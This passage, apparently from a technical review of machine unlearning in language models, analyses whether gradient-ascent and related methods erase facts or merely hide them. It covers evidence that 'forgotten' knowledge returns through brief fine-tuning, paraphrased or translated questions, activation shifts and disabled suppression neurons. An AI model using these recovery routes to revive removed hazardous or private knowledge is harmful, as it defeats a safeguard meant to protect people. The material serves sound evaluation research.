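| Method | Distance from the original weights | Score after unlearning | Score after fine-tuning on retained data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26 | 0.479 | 0.552 |
| Selective pruning | 464 | 0.515 | 0.513 |
| Chen and colleagues' pruning method | 443 | 0.429 | 0.417 |

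RMU initially removed more of the targeted knowledge than selective pruning while changing the weights about one-eighteenth as much, but fine-tuning restored most of it. The weights of the two pruned models changed by similar amounts and neither model recovered, but one lost much more of the targeted knowledge than the other. The model that lost more also lost more general knowledge, and its score on a broad test fell from 0.788 to 0.668.

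Chen and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to which weights the pruning removed. A weight's gradient is proportional to the activity of its input, so fine-tuning on retained data barely moves weights whose inputs are active only on forgotten material. Changes of any size to those weights therefore survive. The explanation is weaker when the attacker also has the forgotten texts, because fine-tuning on them activates those inputs again.

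Where unrestricted training changes the network therefore matters at least as much as how much it changes. When Guo and colleagues allowed a mask to zero weights anywhere in the network, it zeroed 1.3 percent of those in the attention heads that extract facts for the answer, but only 0.10 percent in the fact look-up layers and 0.12 percent in the feed-forward layers that help with extraction. The mask could have zeroed more weights in the look-up layers, but the loss on the listed prompts did little to concentrate changes there.

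The fourth premise is therefore safest in a weaker form. Erasing a fact may take only a slightly larger change to the weights than hiding it, but in a direction that can't be found from the listed wording. If so, running gradient ascent for longer on the same sentence would mostly make that sentence less likely, while adding a few wordings with little gradient overlap could erase the fact with a modestly larger change.

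## Do the weight changes sit near the output?

The third premise of the smallest-change argument is that the weight changes are in the late layers. Many researchers describe unlearning as shallow in this sense, but few have compared the weights layer by layer. Most inferred where the weights had changed from measurements of gradients or hidden states, which is often unreliable.

### Four ways to locate a change

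Studies of unlearned models use four kinds of measurement.

1. *Gradient size by layer.* This is how strongly a small change to a layer's weights would affect the loss at one moment in training.
2. *Weight change by layer.* This is how far a layer's weights have moved by the end.
3. *Change in hidden states.* Researchers run the original and unlearned models on the same text and compare the vectors after each layer.
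4. *Causal effect.* Researchers move part of one model into the other and see how the answer changes.

A model with two weights shows how these can disagree. The early weight a turns an input of 1 into the hidden value a, and the late weight b turns that into the logit ab. At the start a is 1 and b is 3, so the logit is 3. If training with Adam lowers both weights by 0.5, the logit falls to 1.25.

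| Measurement | Early weight | Late weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | 3 | 1 |
| Weight change | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change in the value computed up to this point | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Share of the lost logit that returns when this weight is restored | 71% | 14% |

The early weight matters more when measured by gradient size or causal effect. The hidden values suggest that the late weight matters more, and the two weights changed by the same amount.

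Comparing hidden states before and after unlearning is especially likely to suggest that the late layers changed most, because each layer adds to a running sum. If unlearning changed what each of 30 layers adds by the same vector, the difference after layer 30 would be three times the difference after layer 10, even though every layer had changed equally.

### Restoring parts of an unlearned model

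An early causal study, *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024), traced the effect of unlearning to the last few layers. It examined the feed-forward parts of the network, which operate in two steps. The first compares the incoming hidden state with many learned patterns and produces a coefficient for each. The second adds up value vectors, one per pattern, weighted by the coefficients. On a common view, the value vectors store facts and the coefficients control which ones the model retrieves.

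The team used DPO and gradient difference, which is GA with a retention term, to make LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B each unlearn ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter. They then restored one kind of component at a time to its original state, usually in five neighbouring layers at once. Their recovery score is 1 when the restored model's logits match the original's and 0 when the restoration brings them no closer.

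Restoring the value vectors never raised the score above 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in only the last two or three layers raised it to 0.8 or more. Restoring the attention outputs from the middle layers onward raised it above 0.3, but mostly by changing the inputs to later feed-forward parts. When Hong and colleagues blocked that effect, attention contributed only about 0.08 in LLaMA and 0.2 in OLMo.

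These results show that the effect of unlearning passes through the late feed-forward parts, but not that the weight changes responsible for it are there. A coefficient depends on the incoming hidden state as well as on the layer's own weights. If it falls from 2 to 0.5, the layer's weights may have changed, or thirty earlier layers may each have slightly altered the layer's input. Setting the coefficient back to 2 undoes the effect in both cases. The value vectors are weights, so their near-zero score is firmer evidence that changes there did little.

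Hong and colleagues left the unembedding out of these tests because it had barely changed, with a cosine above 0.999 before and after unlearning. But a matrix can change by 4.5 percent of its length and still have a cosine of 0.999. The one-row edit worked out earlier changed the Llama 2 row for "1947" by about 5 percent. Because that model's unembedding has 32,000 rows, the cosine for the whole matrix would still be above 0.9999999 after such an edit. The cosine they measured therefore doesn't rule out an output patch of the kind the smallest-change argument describes.

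### Hidden states that diverge late

Hidden states also seem to change mostly in the later layers. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated the TOFU questions about invented authors into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on the questions in one language, then trained the models to unlearn 1 percent of the authors in the same language or another. Their main method was DPO, with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. At the last token of a question, the hidden states before and after unlearning pointed in nearly the same direction through the early and middle layers but diverged in the later ones.

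A second analysis of the same states suggests that they also changed in earlier layers. Xiang and colleagues projected the states onto the two directions along which they varied most. For Chinese questions, the states from before and after unlearning already formed separate clusters at layer 10. For English questions, the clusters overlapped more, but the two states for any one question were still far apart. These earlier changes may not have shown up in the cosines because even unrelated questions have high cosines in Qwen models.

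Transfer between languages is also evidence against a change that affects only the output. A Qwen model fine-tuned in Turkish scored 99 on the Turkish questions about the authors to be forgotten and 11 on the English versions. Unlearning in English nevertheless lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. A change that only made English answer tokens less likely could hardly do that. However, transfer was very uneven. In a model fine-tuned in Chinese, unlearning in English left the Chinese score unchanged on average.

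Xiang and colleagues then tried to reverse the unlearning without retraining. They had a copy of the fine-tuned model unlearn a different group of authors and recorded how its hidden states shifted at each layer. Subtracting this shift from the first unlearned model's hidden states recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Gemma. In Qwen, the correction worked best in the middle and later layers, and GA and NPO gave the same pattern as DPO.

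The shift came from other authors, so it cannot have supplied the missing facts. Those facts must have survived in the weights, hidden by a change that was similar across authors. The recovery figures are upper limits because the team tuned the strength of the correction on the forgotten questions themselves.

### Small changes in every layer

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that forgetting is reversible when only a few layers change and irreversible when many do. Their experiments are better evidence that reversibility is linked to the size of the changes than to the number of layers changed.

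Applying GA once to the language model Yi-6B at the lowest learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, lowered its accuracy at predicting the forget set from 78.9 to 65.4 percent, and brief retraining brought it back to 76.6. Accuracy on the retain set fell almost as much, from 65.5 to 54.0, and returned to 65.2. The retraining used the forget set, so the recovery is weak evidence that the model still held the information.

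The results of 100 unlearning requests in a row are more informative. The table gives forget-set accuracy.

| Learning rate | After GA | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8 | 80.8 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 | 80.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The model collapsed in all three runs but recovered only in the first two. At the low rates, its hidden states kept roughly their original arrangement or returned to it. Retraining on retained or unrelated text restored the arrangement about as well as retraining on the forget set did. At the high rate, the hidden states changed across many layers and stayed changed.

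Xu and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified network, a chain of weight matrices that each change a little. They write the total effect on the output as a sum with one term for every combination of changed layers. The terms for single layers dominate when few layers change, but the terms for combinations of several layers outweigh them when many do.

If each of L layers changes its own output by a fraction e, the final output changes by at most a fraction (1 + e)^L − 1.

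| Layers changed | Change in each | Maximum total change | Part due to layers acting singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 21% | 20% |
| 32 | 10% | 2,011% | 320% |
| 32 | 1% | 37% | 32% |

The last row behaves much like the first because a small change to every layer is also mostly a sum of separate effects. It could therefore produce reversible forgetting just as well as a change to a few layers. We would also expect training to produce this kind of change. In the team's own model, each layer's update is the learning rate times that layer's gradient, so a lower rate makes every update smaller but doesn't reduce the number of layers that change.

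### Gradients point both ways

Results from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) suggest that the smallest change does not lie near the output. If it did, the gradients should be largest there, but in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* they found almost the opposite. They define the G-effect of an unlearning method as the dot product of the gradient of the method's objective and the gradient of the loss on some set of texts. A negative value means that a small training step will raise the loss on those texts.

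The objective in plain GA is the forget-set loss with its sign flipped, so the G-effect on the forget set is minus the squared length of the gradient. The squared length of each layer's gradient also determines that layer's share of the smallest change in Euclidean distance. When plain GA was used to unlearn 5 percent of TOFU from Llama-2-7B over about 60 steps, this squared length was much larger in layers 1 to 11 than in the middle or late layers.

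The finding counts against the third premise, with two qualifications. First, the unembedding also had a notably large G-effect, which stayed well away from zero late in training, when the values for other layers had shrunk. Second, the effect was close to zero at first and strongest between steps 20 and 40, when training was also badly damaging the model's performance on other texts. The large values in early layers may therefore reflect how GA ruins a model more than how it first breaks a listed continuation.

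In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) added up the absolute gradients on the forget set for each layer and found a surge in the last two. (This is a different team from Guo, Syed and colleagues.) But training only those two layers produced poor forgetting. They suspect that the surge reflects the layers' role in producing the output and has little to do with where the knowledge is.

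The results need not conflict. Wang's team squared the gradients, which gives large entries more weight, and grouped the layers in blocks of eleven, which could hide a surge confined to two layers. The teams also used different models and forget sets.

The poor forgetting is harder to interpret because Guo, Wen and colleagues measured it with multiple-choice questions. Guo, Syed and colleagues found that a change near the output can suppress a sentence and leave multiple-choice answers intact. The test therefore suggests that changing the last two layers doesn't erase a fact, but it doesn't show whether such a change is enough to suppress a listed sentence.

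Their own method starts with ordinary gradient-difference unlearning. It then takes a block of layers from the unlearned model, puts it back into the original model, freezes everything else and trains the block again. The idea is that some layers learn to mask the knowledge, which keeps the others from being trained further, and that retraining a block among unmodified layers avoids this.

They tested this on Llama 3 8B with questions about the years of historical events. Gradient difference and the re-insertion method both lowered accuracy from 63.2 percent to about 26 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. They then retrained each model on some of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose to 68.3 percent after gradient difference but only to 36.0 percent after re-insertion. Gradient difference was free to change every layer, but it evidently left most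 of them able to support the old answers.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) turn the causal approach into a single number, the Unlearning Depth Score. The score is 0 if a fact is intact inside the network and 1 if it is as absent as in a model retrained without the forget set. Calculating it requires the original, retrained and unlearned models.

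1. Run the original model on a question and its correct answer, and record the log-probabilities of the answer tokens that state the fact.
2. Run it again, but after one layer replace its hidden states with those of the retrained model, at the positions that predict these tokens. The original model's remaining layers finish the computation. Record the average fall in log-probability, and repeat for every layer. A large fall means that the original's states at that layer contain something the retrained model lacks.
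3. Keep only the layers where the fall is above 0.05, and repeat the swap there with the unlearned model's hidden states.
4. For each layer, divide the fall from step 3 by the fall from step 2. Count negative results as 0 and results above 1 as 1.
5. Average these ratios over the layers, giving more weight to layers with a larger fall in step 2. Then average over all the questions.

The table shows part of the calculation for one fact, that an invented author writes "historical fiction". The model has 16 layers, numbered from 0, and had learned through DPO to answer "I don't know".

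| Layer | Fall with retrained model's states | Fall with unlearned model's states | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 |

The weighted average of these five ratios is 0.20, and the score over all layers is 0.209. Most of the fact was still available to the original model's later layers.

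A common alternative, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to each hidden state. On the same example, it produced an erasure score of 0.801 and showed the fact as completely erased in layers 7 to 13. Unlearning had changed those hidden states enough that applying the unembedding to them no longer produced the answer, but later layers could still recover it. A change in the middle layers therefore does not prove that the fact was erased.

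Lee and colleagues checked 20 measures on 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. Given one model from each group, the depth score ranked them correctly 97 percent of the time. Two of the measures Xu's team relied on, one comparing the arrangement of hidden states and one based on squared gradients, were right only 65 and 71 percent of the time. These two are therefore poor guides to whether knowledge remains, even if they measure damage to the network well.

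The following scores are for Llama-3.2-1B after unlearning 10 percent of TOFU. For each method, the team chose the settings that best balanced forgetting, privacy and utility, judged by the model's outputs.

| Method | How it trains the model | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Imitates the original's predictions with the correct token's logit lowered | 0.871 |
| AltPO | Prefers plausible alternative answers | 0.816 |
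| SimNPO | NPO without the comparison to the original model | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | Prefers "I don't know" to the correct answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | Scrambles hidden states | 0.667 |
| NPO | Bounded alternative to GA | 0.619 |
| GradDiff | GA with a loss on the retain set | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | Ordinary training on "I don't know" | 0.251 |

A score of 0.77 best separated the models that had seen the forget set from those that had not. GA with retention scored well below that, but it changed more than the final output. A model retrained without half of the forgotten authors scored 0.496. The score depends on the settings as well as the method. Raising NPO's learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ increased its score by 0.199, as one would expect if larger steps reach further into the network.

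Depth also varied between kinds of question. In one IdkNLL model, the averages were as follows.

| Type of question | Number | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
| Description | 162 | 0.042 |
| Book or other title | 88 | 0.038 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a denial of the fact when the answer is yes or no, but is unrelated in meaning to an answer that is a name or a title. This explanation applies only to training on refusals, so the pattern may not hold for gradient ascent.

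Despite its name, the score doesn't show which layers changed. Late layers usually get the most weight. In the "historical fiction" example, a model that left the first four listed layers untouched and removed the fact completely at layer 15 would score 0.40. A middle-range score can therefore mean partial erasure in many layers or complete suppression in the last few. The swap also keeps the original model's hidden states at the author's name, and attention in later layers can still read them. If unlearning damaged the look-up at the name, the damage would affect the score only after the layers that normally bring the fact to the end of the prompt.

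### New suppression beside the old knowledge

An answer can become unlikely because the parts of the network that support it grow weaker or because other parts start to oppose it. If one neuron adds 3 to the answer's logit and unlearning trains another to subtract 4, the answer disappears, but disabling the second neuron brings it back. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, call neurons of the second kind spurious unlearning neurons. (Here a neuron is any single number in the output of an attention or feed-forward component.)

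To find which neurons support or oppose an answer, the team multiplied each neuron's value by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that value. A neuron supports the answer if this product is positive and opposes it if the product is negative. The team compared these products before and after unlearning facts about celebrities in Llama-3.2-3B. For most methods, including gradient ascent, opposition grew much more than support shrank. The growth in opposition can't be a side effect of the answer becoming unlikely, because a lower probability by itself brings both kinds of product closer to zero.

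Retraining showed that the opposition was fragile. Yang and colleagues retrained each model on a tenth of the forgotten facts, then tested it on other forgotten facts that it had been getting wrong. The model unlearned with GA answered 68 percent of these correctly, and the one unlearned with gradient difference answered 48 percent. Each question had three options, so guessing would give about 33 percent. When they added a penalty to gradient difference that discourages opposition from growing, the model recovered only 15 percent.

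Under gradient difference, support for the answer fell only in the last layers, but new opposition to it arose mainly in the query and key parts of attention, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. This pattern fits neither a purely late change nor an even one. It is consistent with the restoration experiments by Hong and colleagues, in which attention mattered mostly through its effect on later feed-forward parts. If attention stops passing on the relevant information, the coefficients in those later parts will change even if the weights there do not.

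### The best layers to edit

Researchers studying real models cannot know exactly what the training data contained or which facts depend on which others. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) avoid this problem by using an artificial language in which every sentence gives a subject's value for one of six relations. They trained a small six-layer Pythia model on 120,000 subjects until it could recall about 95 percent of the facts. They then fine-tuned it to give different answers. This is easier to control than GA, but it is a different objective.

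Training a single layer, or only its attention or feed-forward part, was enough to change one fact or ten. For one fact, training fewer layers generally did less damage to other facts. For ten facts, the choice of layer mattered more, and other facts were best preserved by changing the feed-forward part of the first or last layer, or the attention part of the last. So changes near the output can be among the best options for a small edit, as can changes near the input.

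The model was much harder to change when it had to forget a whole relation, which meant giving the same answer for every subject. In principle, it could have kept all its knowledge and learned to output one token whenever that relation came up. Instead, training produced the new behaviour for nearly all subjects but reduced accuracy on the remaining facts to between 70 and 80 percent.

Even so, the change did not always erase the information. In another version of the data, the first relation completely determined the second. Fine-tuning all the weights to forget the first relation left the second almost intact, so the model still held the information in another form. Lower-rank updates removed more of the second relation. The model was especially likely to forget the first relation but keep the second when training included the last feed-forward part or the first attention part.

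Iofinova and Alistarh also tried to predict the best layers to change using causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues had used in developing ROME. The results matched the best layer for ROME but did not show that the last layers were useful for fine-tuning. At least in this small model, then, using causal tracing to find where a fact is recalled is not a reliable way to choose which layers to train.

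### Which meaning of "local" fits?

None of these studies shows that the weight changes are concentrated near the output. Changes in every layer are more likely, because early layers can have larger gradients and Adam moves weights by similar amounts whatever their gradients. Much of the effect on hidden states and answers does appear in late layers, though. "Local in weights" is therefore the least supported reading of the third premise.

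The unembedding results are compatible with some change local to output tokens. But the transfer from English to Turkish and the recovery of facts using a shift taken from other authors both suggest more general suppression.

The evidence is strongest for a change that is local in inputs, provided that training includes a retention term. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, Xu and colleagues found that a single round of plain GA lowered accuracy by 18.6 points on the forget set and 14.6 on the retain set. When training also included a loss on the retain set, the drops were 10.4 and 2.0 points. But Hong and colleagues found that, even with a retention term, answers to unrelated questions also drifted from the original model's as unlearning continued, although their measure counts harmless rewording as drift.

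The smallest-change argument can still hold after this correction if paraphrases have little gradient overlap with the listed text. But comparing the forget and retain sets shows only that GA can distinguish one body of text from another, not whether the change depends on the subject of the forgotten text or on its exact words.

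## Does forgetting follow the wording as the argument predicts?

Researchers test whether gradient ascent (GA) suppresses a fact or only its wording by asking an unlearned model for the fact in forms that the forget set left out. Forgetting is usually weaker in these forms, especially when the answer has to use different tokens. But how much weaker depends on how the model learned the fact, and few of the results favour the smallest-change argument over competing explanations.

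### Three predictions

The gradient-overlap formula predicts that forgetting at an unlisted wording will track that wording's overlap with the listed one. Adding wordings to the forget set should also broaden forgetting. Suppose K listed wordings all have overlap c with one another and with an unlisted wording. The smallest change that lowers every listed logit by m lowers the unlisted one by

m × Kc / (1 + (K − 1)c).

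In the earlier example, the probability of 1947 falls from 0.9 to 0.1 after every listed wording. The table shows its probability after an unlisted wording.

| Listed wordings | Overlap 0.2 | Overlap 0.5 | Overlap 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Extra wordings help a lot when overlap is low and hardly at all when it is high.

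Finally, stricter retention should narrow forgetting, at least where the paraphrases resemble the retained prompts. None of the experiments below tests this, because none varies the retention strength while keeping the suppression of the listed text the same.

### Four question formats

Ye and colleagues built a benchmark called ORT to measure how far forgetting carries over between formats. It covers 200 well-known people and uses fill-in-the-blank items, plain questions, multiple choice and answers spelled out one character at a time. The multiple-choice items test the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank ones, and the spelled-out items test the same facts as the plain questions.

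For each person, they ran GA for five epochs on more than 300 passages of ordinary text. They trained a low-rank update and apparently used no retention term. They unlearned one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people. The table shows the percentage drop in the probability of the correct answer.

| Format | Llama 3 8B, forgotten person | Llama 3 8B, retained facts | Mistral 7B, forgotten person | Mistral 7B, retained facts |
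|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank | 49 | 21 | 41 | 16 |
| Question | 42 | 8 | 42 | 16 |
| Multiple choice | 20 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Spelled-out answer | 15 | 4 | 55 | 42 |

Forgetting carried over well from passages to questions, although the forget set contained no questions. It carried over much less to answers that use other tokens. We would expect this if the prompts' gradients overlap but the answer tokens' gradients mostly don't, though Ye and colleagues did not measure gradients. The forget set also had 300 passages per person, which covered many wordings, so we can learn little from the benchmark about what happens when a developer lists a single sentence.

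Most of Mistral's large drop on spelled-out answers is general damage, so it isn't the exception it appears to be. Subtracting the fall on retained facts leaves a drop of 13 points for spelled-out answers and 26 for plain questions. On Llama 3, the same subtraction leaves 10 and 34.

The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret because each item displays the correct answer. The model only has to recognise it, and could score 25 percent by guessing if the items have four options. In that case, Llama 3's fall from 71.5 to 57.2 percent is 31 percent of the distance to the guessing score. The table gives 20 percent because it reports the fall as a share of the original score. Spelled-out answers don't have this problem, but they require an unusual skill, and Mistral gave them a probability of only 27 percent before unlearning.

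The effect of methods that train on questions depends more on the prompt's format. Rejection tuning, which trains the model to reply with a refusal, reduced Llama 3's answers by 58 percent on questions, 34 percent on fill-in-the-blank items and 6 percent on multiple choice. It also reduced answers to retained questions by 48 percent, so the model had largely learned to refuse questions. NPO, which trained on the same kind of passages as GA, gave nearly the same results on Llama 3 in all four formats.

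### Making the model mistake one person for another

Ye and colleagues propose a different kind of change, rank-one concept redirection (ROCR), which alters how the model represents a person's name before the model works out an answer. To unlearn Stephen King, they redirect his name to Donald Trump in three steps.

1. Run five sentences that contain King's name through the model. At the last token of the name, average the activations that enter the second matrix of a feed-forward part. Call the result k.
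2. Average the hidden states for Trump's name at the same layer, and compute the shift R that would turn King's hidden state into Trump's.
3. Add to the feed-forward matrix a rank-one correction, which simplifies to RkᵀP / (1 + kᵀPk).

The matrix P removes the directions that ordinary text uses, which Ye and colleagues estimate from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. An activation entirely in those directions gives the same output as before. For King's name, the correction achieves a fraction s/(1 + s) of the desired shift, where s = kᵀPk. If s is 9, the hidden state moves 90 percent of the desired distance.

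The main experiments edited layers 4 to 6. On Llama 3, the probability of the correct answer fell by 71 percent for questions, 60 percent for fill-in-the-blank items, 24 percent for multiple choice and 29 percent for spelled-out answers. On retained facts, it fell by no more than 8 percent in any format. The table compares the two methods in percentage points, after subtracting the fall on retained facts.

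| Format | GA, Llama 3 | ROCR, Llama 3 | GA, Mistral | ROCR, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank | 28 | 52 | 25 | 38 |
| Question | 34 | 68 | 26 | 52 |
| Multiple choice | 12 | 21 | 2 | 17 |
| Spelled-out answer | 10 | 27 | 13 | 25 |

ROCR produced more forgetting than GA in every format. But its effect also weakened in the two formats that use other tokens, mostly by about the same proportion as GA's. On Mistral, both methods affected spelled-out answers about half as much as questions. The clearest exception was multiple choice on Mistral, where GA caused almost no forgetting and ROCR did much better. An edit to the name should affect all the formats about equally, so part of the gap between formats probably comes from the tests themselves. The raw scores therefore overstate how closely GA's forgetting is tied to particular tokens.

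The effect was strongest in fairly early layers and weakened in later ones, which agrees with the TULIP experiments on where a model forms its answer. Ye and colleagues don't report how far ROCR moves the weights, so its success isn't evidence that broad forgetting needs a larger change.

ROCR may not erase anything either. In tests with four people as replacements, forgetting was almost always stronger the more popular the replacement was on Wikipedia. Well-known replacements may work better because the model has more facts about them to use instead. The facts about King could still be in the later layers, and a question that doesn't name him, such as who wrote *Carrie*, might well bypass the edit.

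### Facts learned from one description or several

ORT uses facts from pretraining, so nobody knows how often or in what words they appeared in the models' training data. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, controlled both by training models on invented facts. One dataset has 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 people, and 100 of those facts are to be forgotten. The other is based on TOFU, with 40 facts about two authors to be forgotten.

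They taught each fact through either one description or three paraphrases. They then ran GA without a retention term for up to 75 steps on the exact training text, one new description, or three new ones. They tested the models on both the training text and fresh paraphrases.

Their score for a whole run is 0.5 if the model loses the targeted facts and the facts it should keep at the same rate, and 1 if it loses only the targeted ones. The table shows the scores for GA on the exact training text.

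| Model and facts | One description: tested on training text | One description: tested on new paraphrases | Three descriptions: tested on training text | Three descriptions: tested on new paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, families | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3 8B, families | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B, families | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 7B, authors | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

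Forgetting was more selective on the training text than on paraphrases in all eight comparisons, as the smallest-change argument predicts. The average gap was 0.12 for facts learned from one description and 0.06 for facts learned from three. The gap shrank in Llama 3 and Gemma because forgetting carried over better to paraphrases, and in the two Llama 2 cases because forgetting became less selective on the training text. The author facts are a weak test of paraphrases because the models gave the answers to unseen paraphrases a probability of only 0.12 to 0.16 before unlearning.

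The choice of unlearning text made a modest difference. For family facts learned from one description, GA on a new description always gave a better paraphrase score than GA on the training text, by 0.03 to 0.05. Using three new descriptions instead of one improved the paraphrase score in six of eight comparisons, but by only about 0.01 on average. This gain may have been small because the number of steps stayed the same, so each text received about a third as many updates. It could also have been small if the new descriptions overlapped heavily with one another, as in the last column of the first table.

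Facts that a model learned together were hard to unlearn separately. Wu and colleagues taught some models the family facts through passages that each summarised everything about one person. GA then scored between 0.45 and 0.54, so it removed retained facts about as quickly as targeted ones. The scores rose by 0.04 to 0.13 when the forget set covered whole people instead of scattered facts, and by 0.10 to 0.14 when the passages gave each fact its own sentence. Gradient overlap could explain this if facts from the same passage come to share gradients, but the overlap would then depend on the text that taught a fact as well as on the fact's meaning.

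### Adding paraphrases to the forget set

Other studies also find mixed benefits from adding wordings. *Recover-to-Forget* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared low-rank unlearning of a 7-billion-weight model using one prompt per fact with unlearning using the average gradient over five paraphrases. The paraphrases raised the rate at which the model stopped giving the targeted answer from 68.2 to 74.9 percent on facts about real people and from 65.7 to 71.5 percent on hazardous knowledge. General performance fell by about half a percentage point. The method trains towards a replacement answer instead of using plain GA, so it tests the broadening prediction only indirectly.

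Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning That Lasts* that forgetting was broadly similar with and without paraphrases in training. This is consistent with the overlap formula, which predicts that adding paraphrases helps little when the listed and tested wordings already overlap strongly. But without measured overlaps, the formula would also be consistent with a difference in forgetting.

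The clearest benefit of rewording appears in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, and it may come from breaking up a shared template. Many TOFU questions about authors' names begin the same way, as do their answers, and GA suppressed these stock phrases more than the names. After GPT-4o reworded the questions, the loss grew at about the same rate on the stock phrases and the names.

With the reworded set, the model stopped giving the names after fewer steps of unlearning. After 50 steps, fine-tuning on similar questions about other authors no longer brought the names back. On retained questions, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.41 with the reworded set and 0.10 with the original, largely because forgetting took fewer steps with the reworded set.

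A simple calculation shows how a shared template could have this effect. Suppose each listed text's gradient has two perpendicular parts of equal length, one for the template and one for the fact. If only one text is listed, the smallest change that lowers its logit by m also lowers the logit after a reworded question by m/2, because the reworded question shares only the fact part.

When ten facts share a template, all ten gradients push along the template part, which then accounts for 10/11 of each fall. The reworded question therefore falls by only m/11, while a retained question in the same template falls by 10m/11. If each fact has its own template, the reworded question again falls by m/2 and the retained question is protected.

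A longer forget set can therefore tie forgetting more closely to the wording if its texts all look alike. Retention could also broaden forgetting, contrary to the earlier prediction. If the retain set used the same template, protecting it would force GA to rely more on the fact part.

### Overlap measured during unlearning

Most of these studies infer overlap from its effects. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026; not the TULIP team) measured overlap directly during plain GA in *Confess What You Know*. They taught a model facts about TOFU's invented authors, then unlearned five facts about each of 20 authors and left five others about each out of the forget set. The table shows the average probability of the correct answers.

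| Facts | Before GA | After 24 steps | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the forget set | 0.995 | 0.650 | 0.312 |
| Same authors, not in the forget set | 0.996 | 0.901 | 0.624 |
| Other authors | 0.995 | 0.888 | 0.658 |

At every step, they computed the dot product between the forget-set gradient and the gradient for each group of facts. The unlisted facts about the same authors had about the same dot product as facts about other authors. Their probabilities also fell at about the same rate, so sharing an author's name with the forget set did not noticeably increase forgetting.

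They also compared three ways to build a forget set without access to the training data. Each set included facts the model had never learned, and the gradients for these facts had cosines of 0.84, 0.46 and 0.28 with the gradient for retained facts. The loss on retained facts rose by 3.53, 0.31 and 0.11 respectively. The loss rose more for sets with higher cosines, but those sets also contained a larger share of facts the model had never learned.

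Both results support the formula as an account of how GA's effects spread. But they concern different facts, while the smallest-change argument depends on the overlap between different wordings of one fact.

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this prediction in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, a study of translations. They use hidden states to measure how much closer a question is to its own translation than to any other question, then choose a few languages for the forget set that should cover the rest. Compared with uniform selection, this reduced the remaining access to the facts in languages outside the forget set by 8 to 27 percent.

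The languages that worked best individually did not reliably make the best set. One possible reason, based on the overlap formula, is that a second wording adds little if its gradient is nearly the same as the first's. But similar hidden states are only a proxy for similar gradients.

### Is it just too little training?

Facts may survive in other wordings because developers stop unlearning before the forgetting has spread. Skow and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation by stopping only after the listed form was almost completely suppressed. They compared each unlearned model with one that had never learned the facts, and chose the first checkpoint that had closed at least 95 percent of the gap in the answers' likelihood.

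Other forms of a question could still elicit the answer. In one example, unlearning with Hindi questions in Roman letters lowered the answer's likelihood after such a question from 0.538 to below 0.001. After the same question in the usual Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. In another example, the right answer still had likelihoods of 0.83 and 0.62 after two phrasings of an English question about an author's name. Insufficient suppression of the listed form therefore can't fully explain why the model still produces the answer.

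On average, forgetting under GA with a retain loss depended much less on wording. The method removed 99.7 percent of the learned advantage in the original language and 96.4 percent when only the question changed language. When the answer changed language too, it removed 110.5 percent, meaning the model gave the answers less probability than a model that had never learned them. It is hard to tell broad forgetting from general damage here.

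Paraphrase tests in English show larger gaps. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), gradient ascent with a retain loss cut a 1-billion-weight Llama model's extraction strength on TOFU from 0.727 to 0.178. The model's worst-case accuracy on paraphrases, which counts a fact as remembered if the model recalls it for any version, fell only from 90.5 to 68.6 percent.

Worst-case scores exaggerate the contrast because they need only one correct answer among many attempts. If each of 15 paraphrases independently had a 5 percent chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed 54 percent of the time. When Singh and colleagues tested 15 paraphrases, some with other questions placed in front, accuracy rose by up to 43 percent for unlearned models. It also rose by 31 percent for the original model, so the difference between these figures is a better guide to what unlearning missed.

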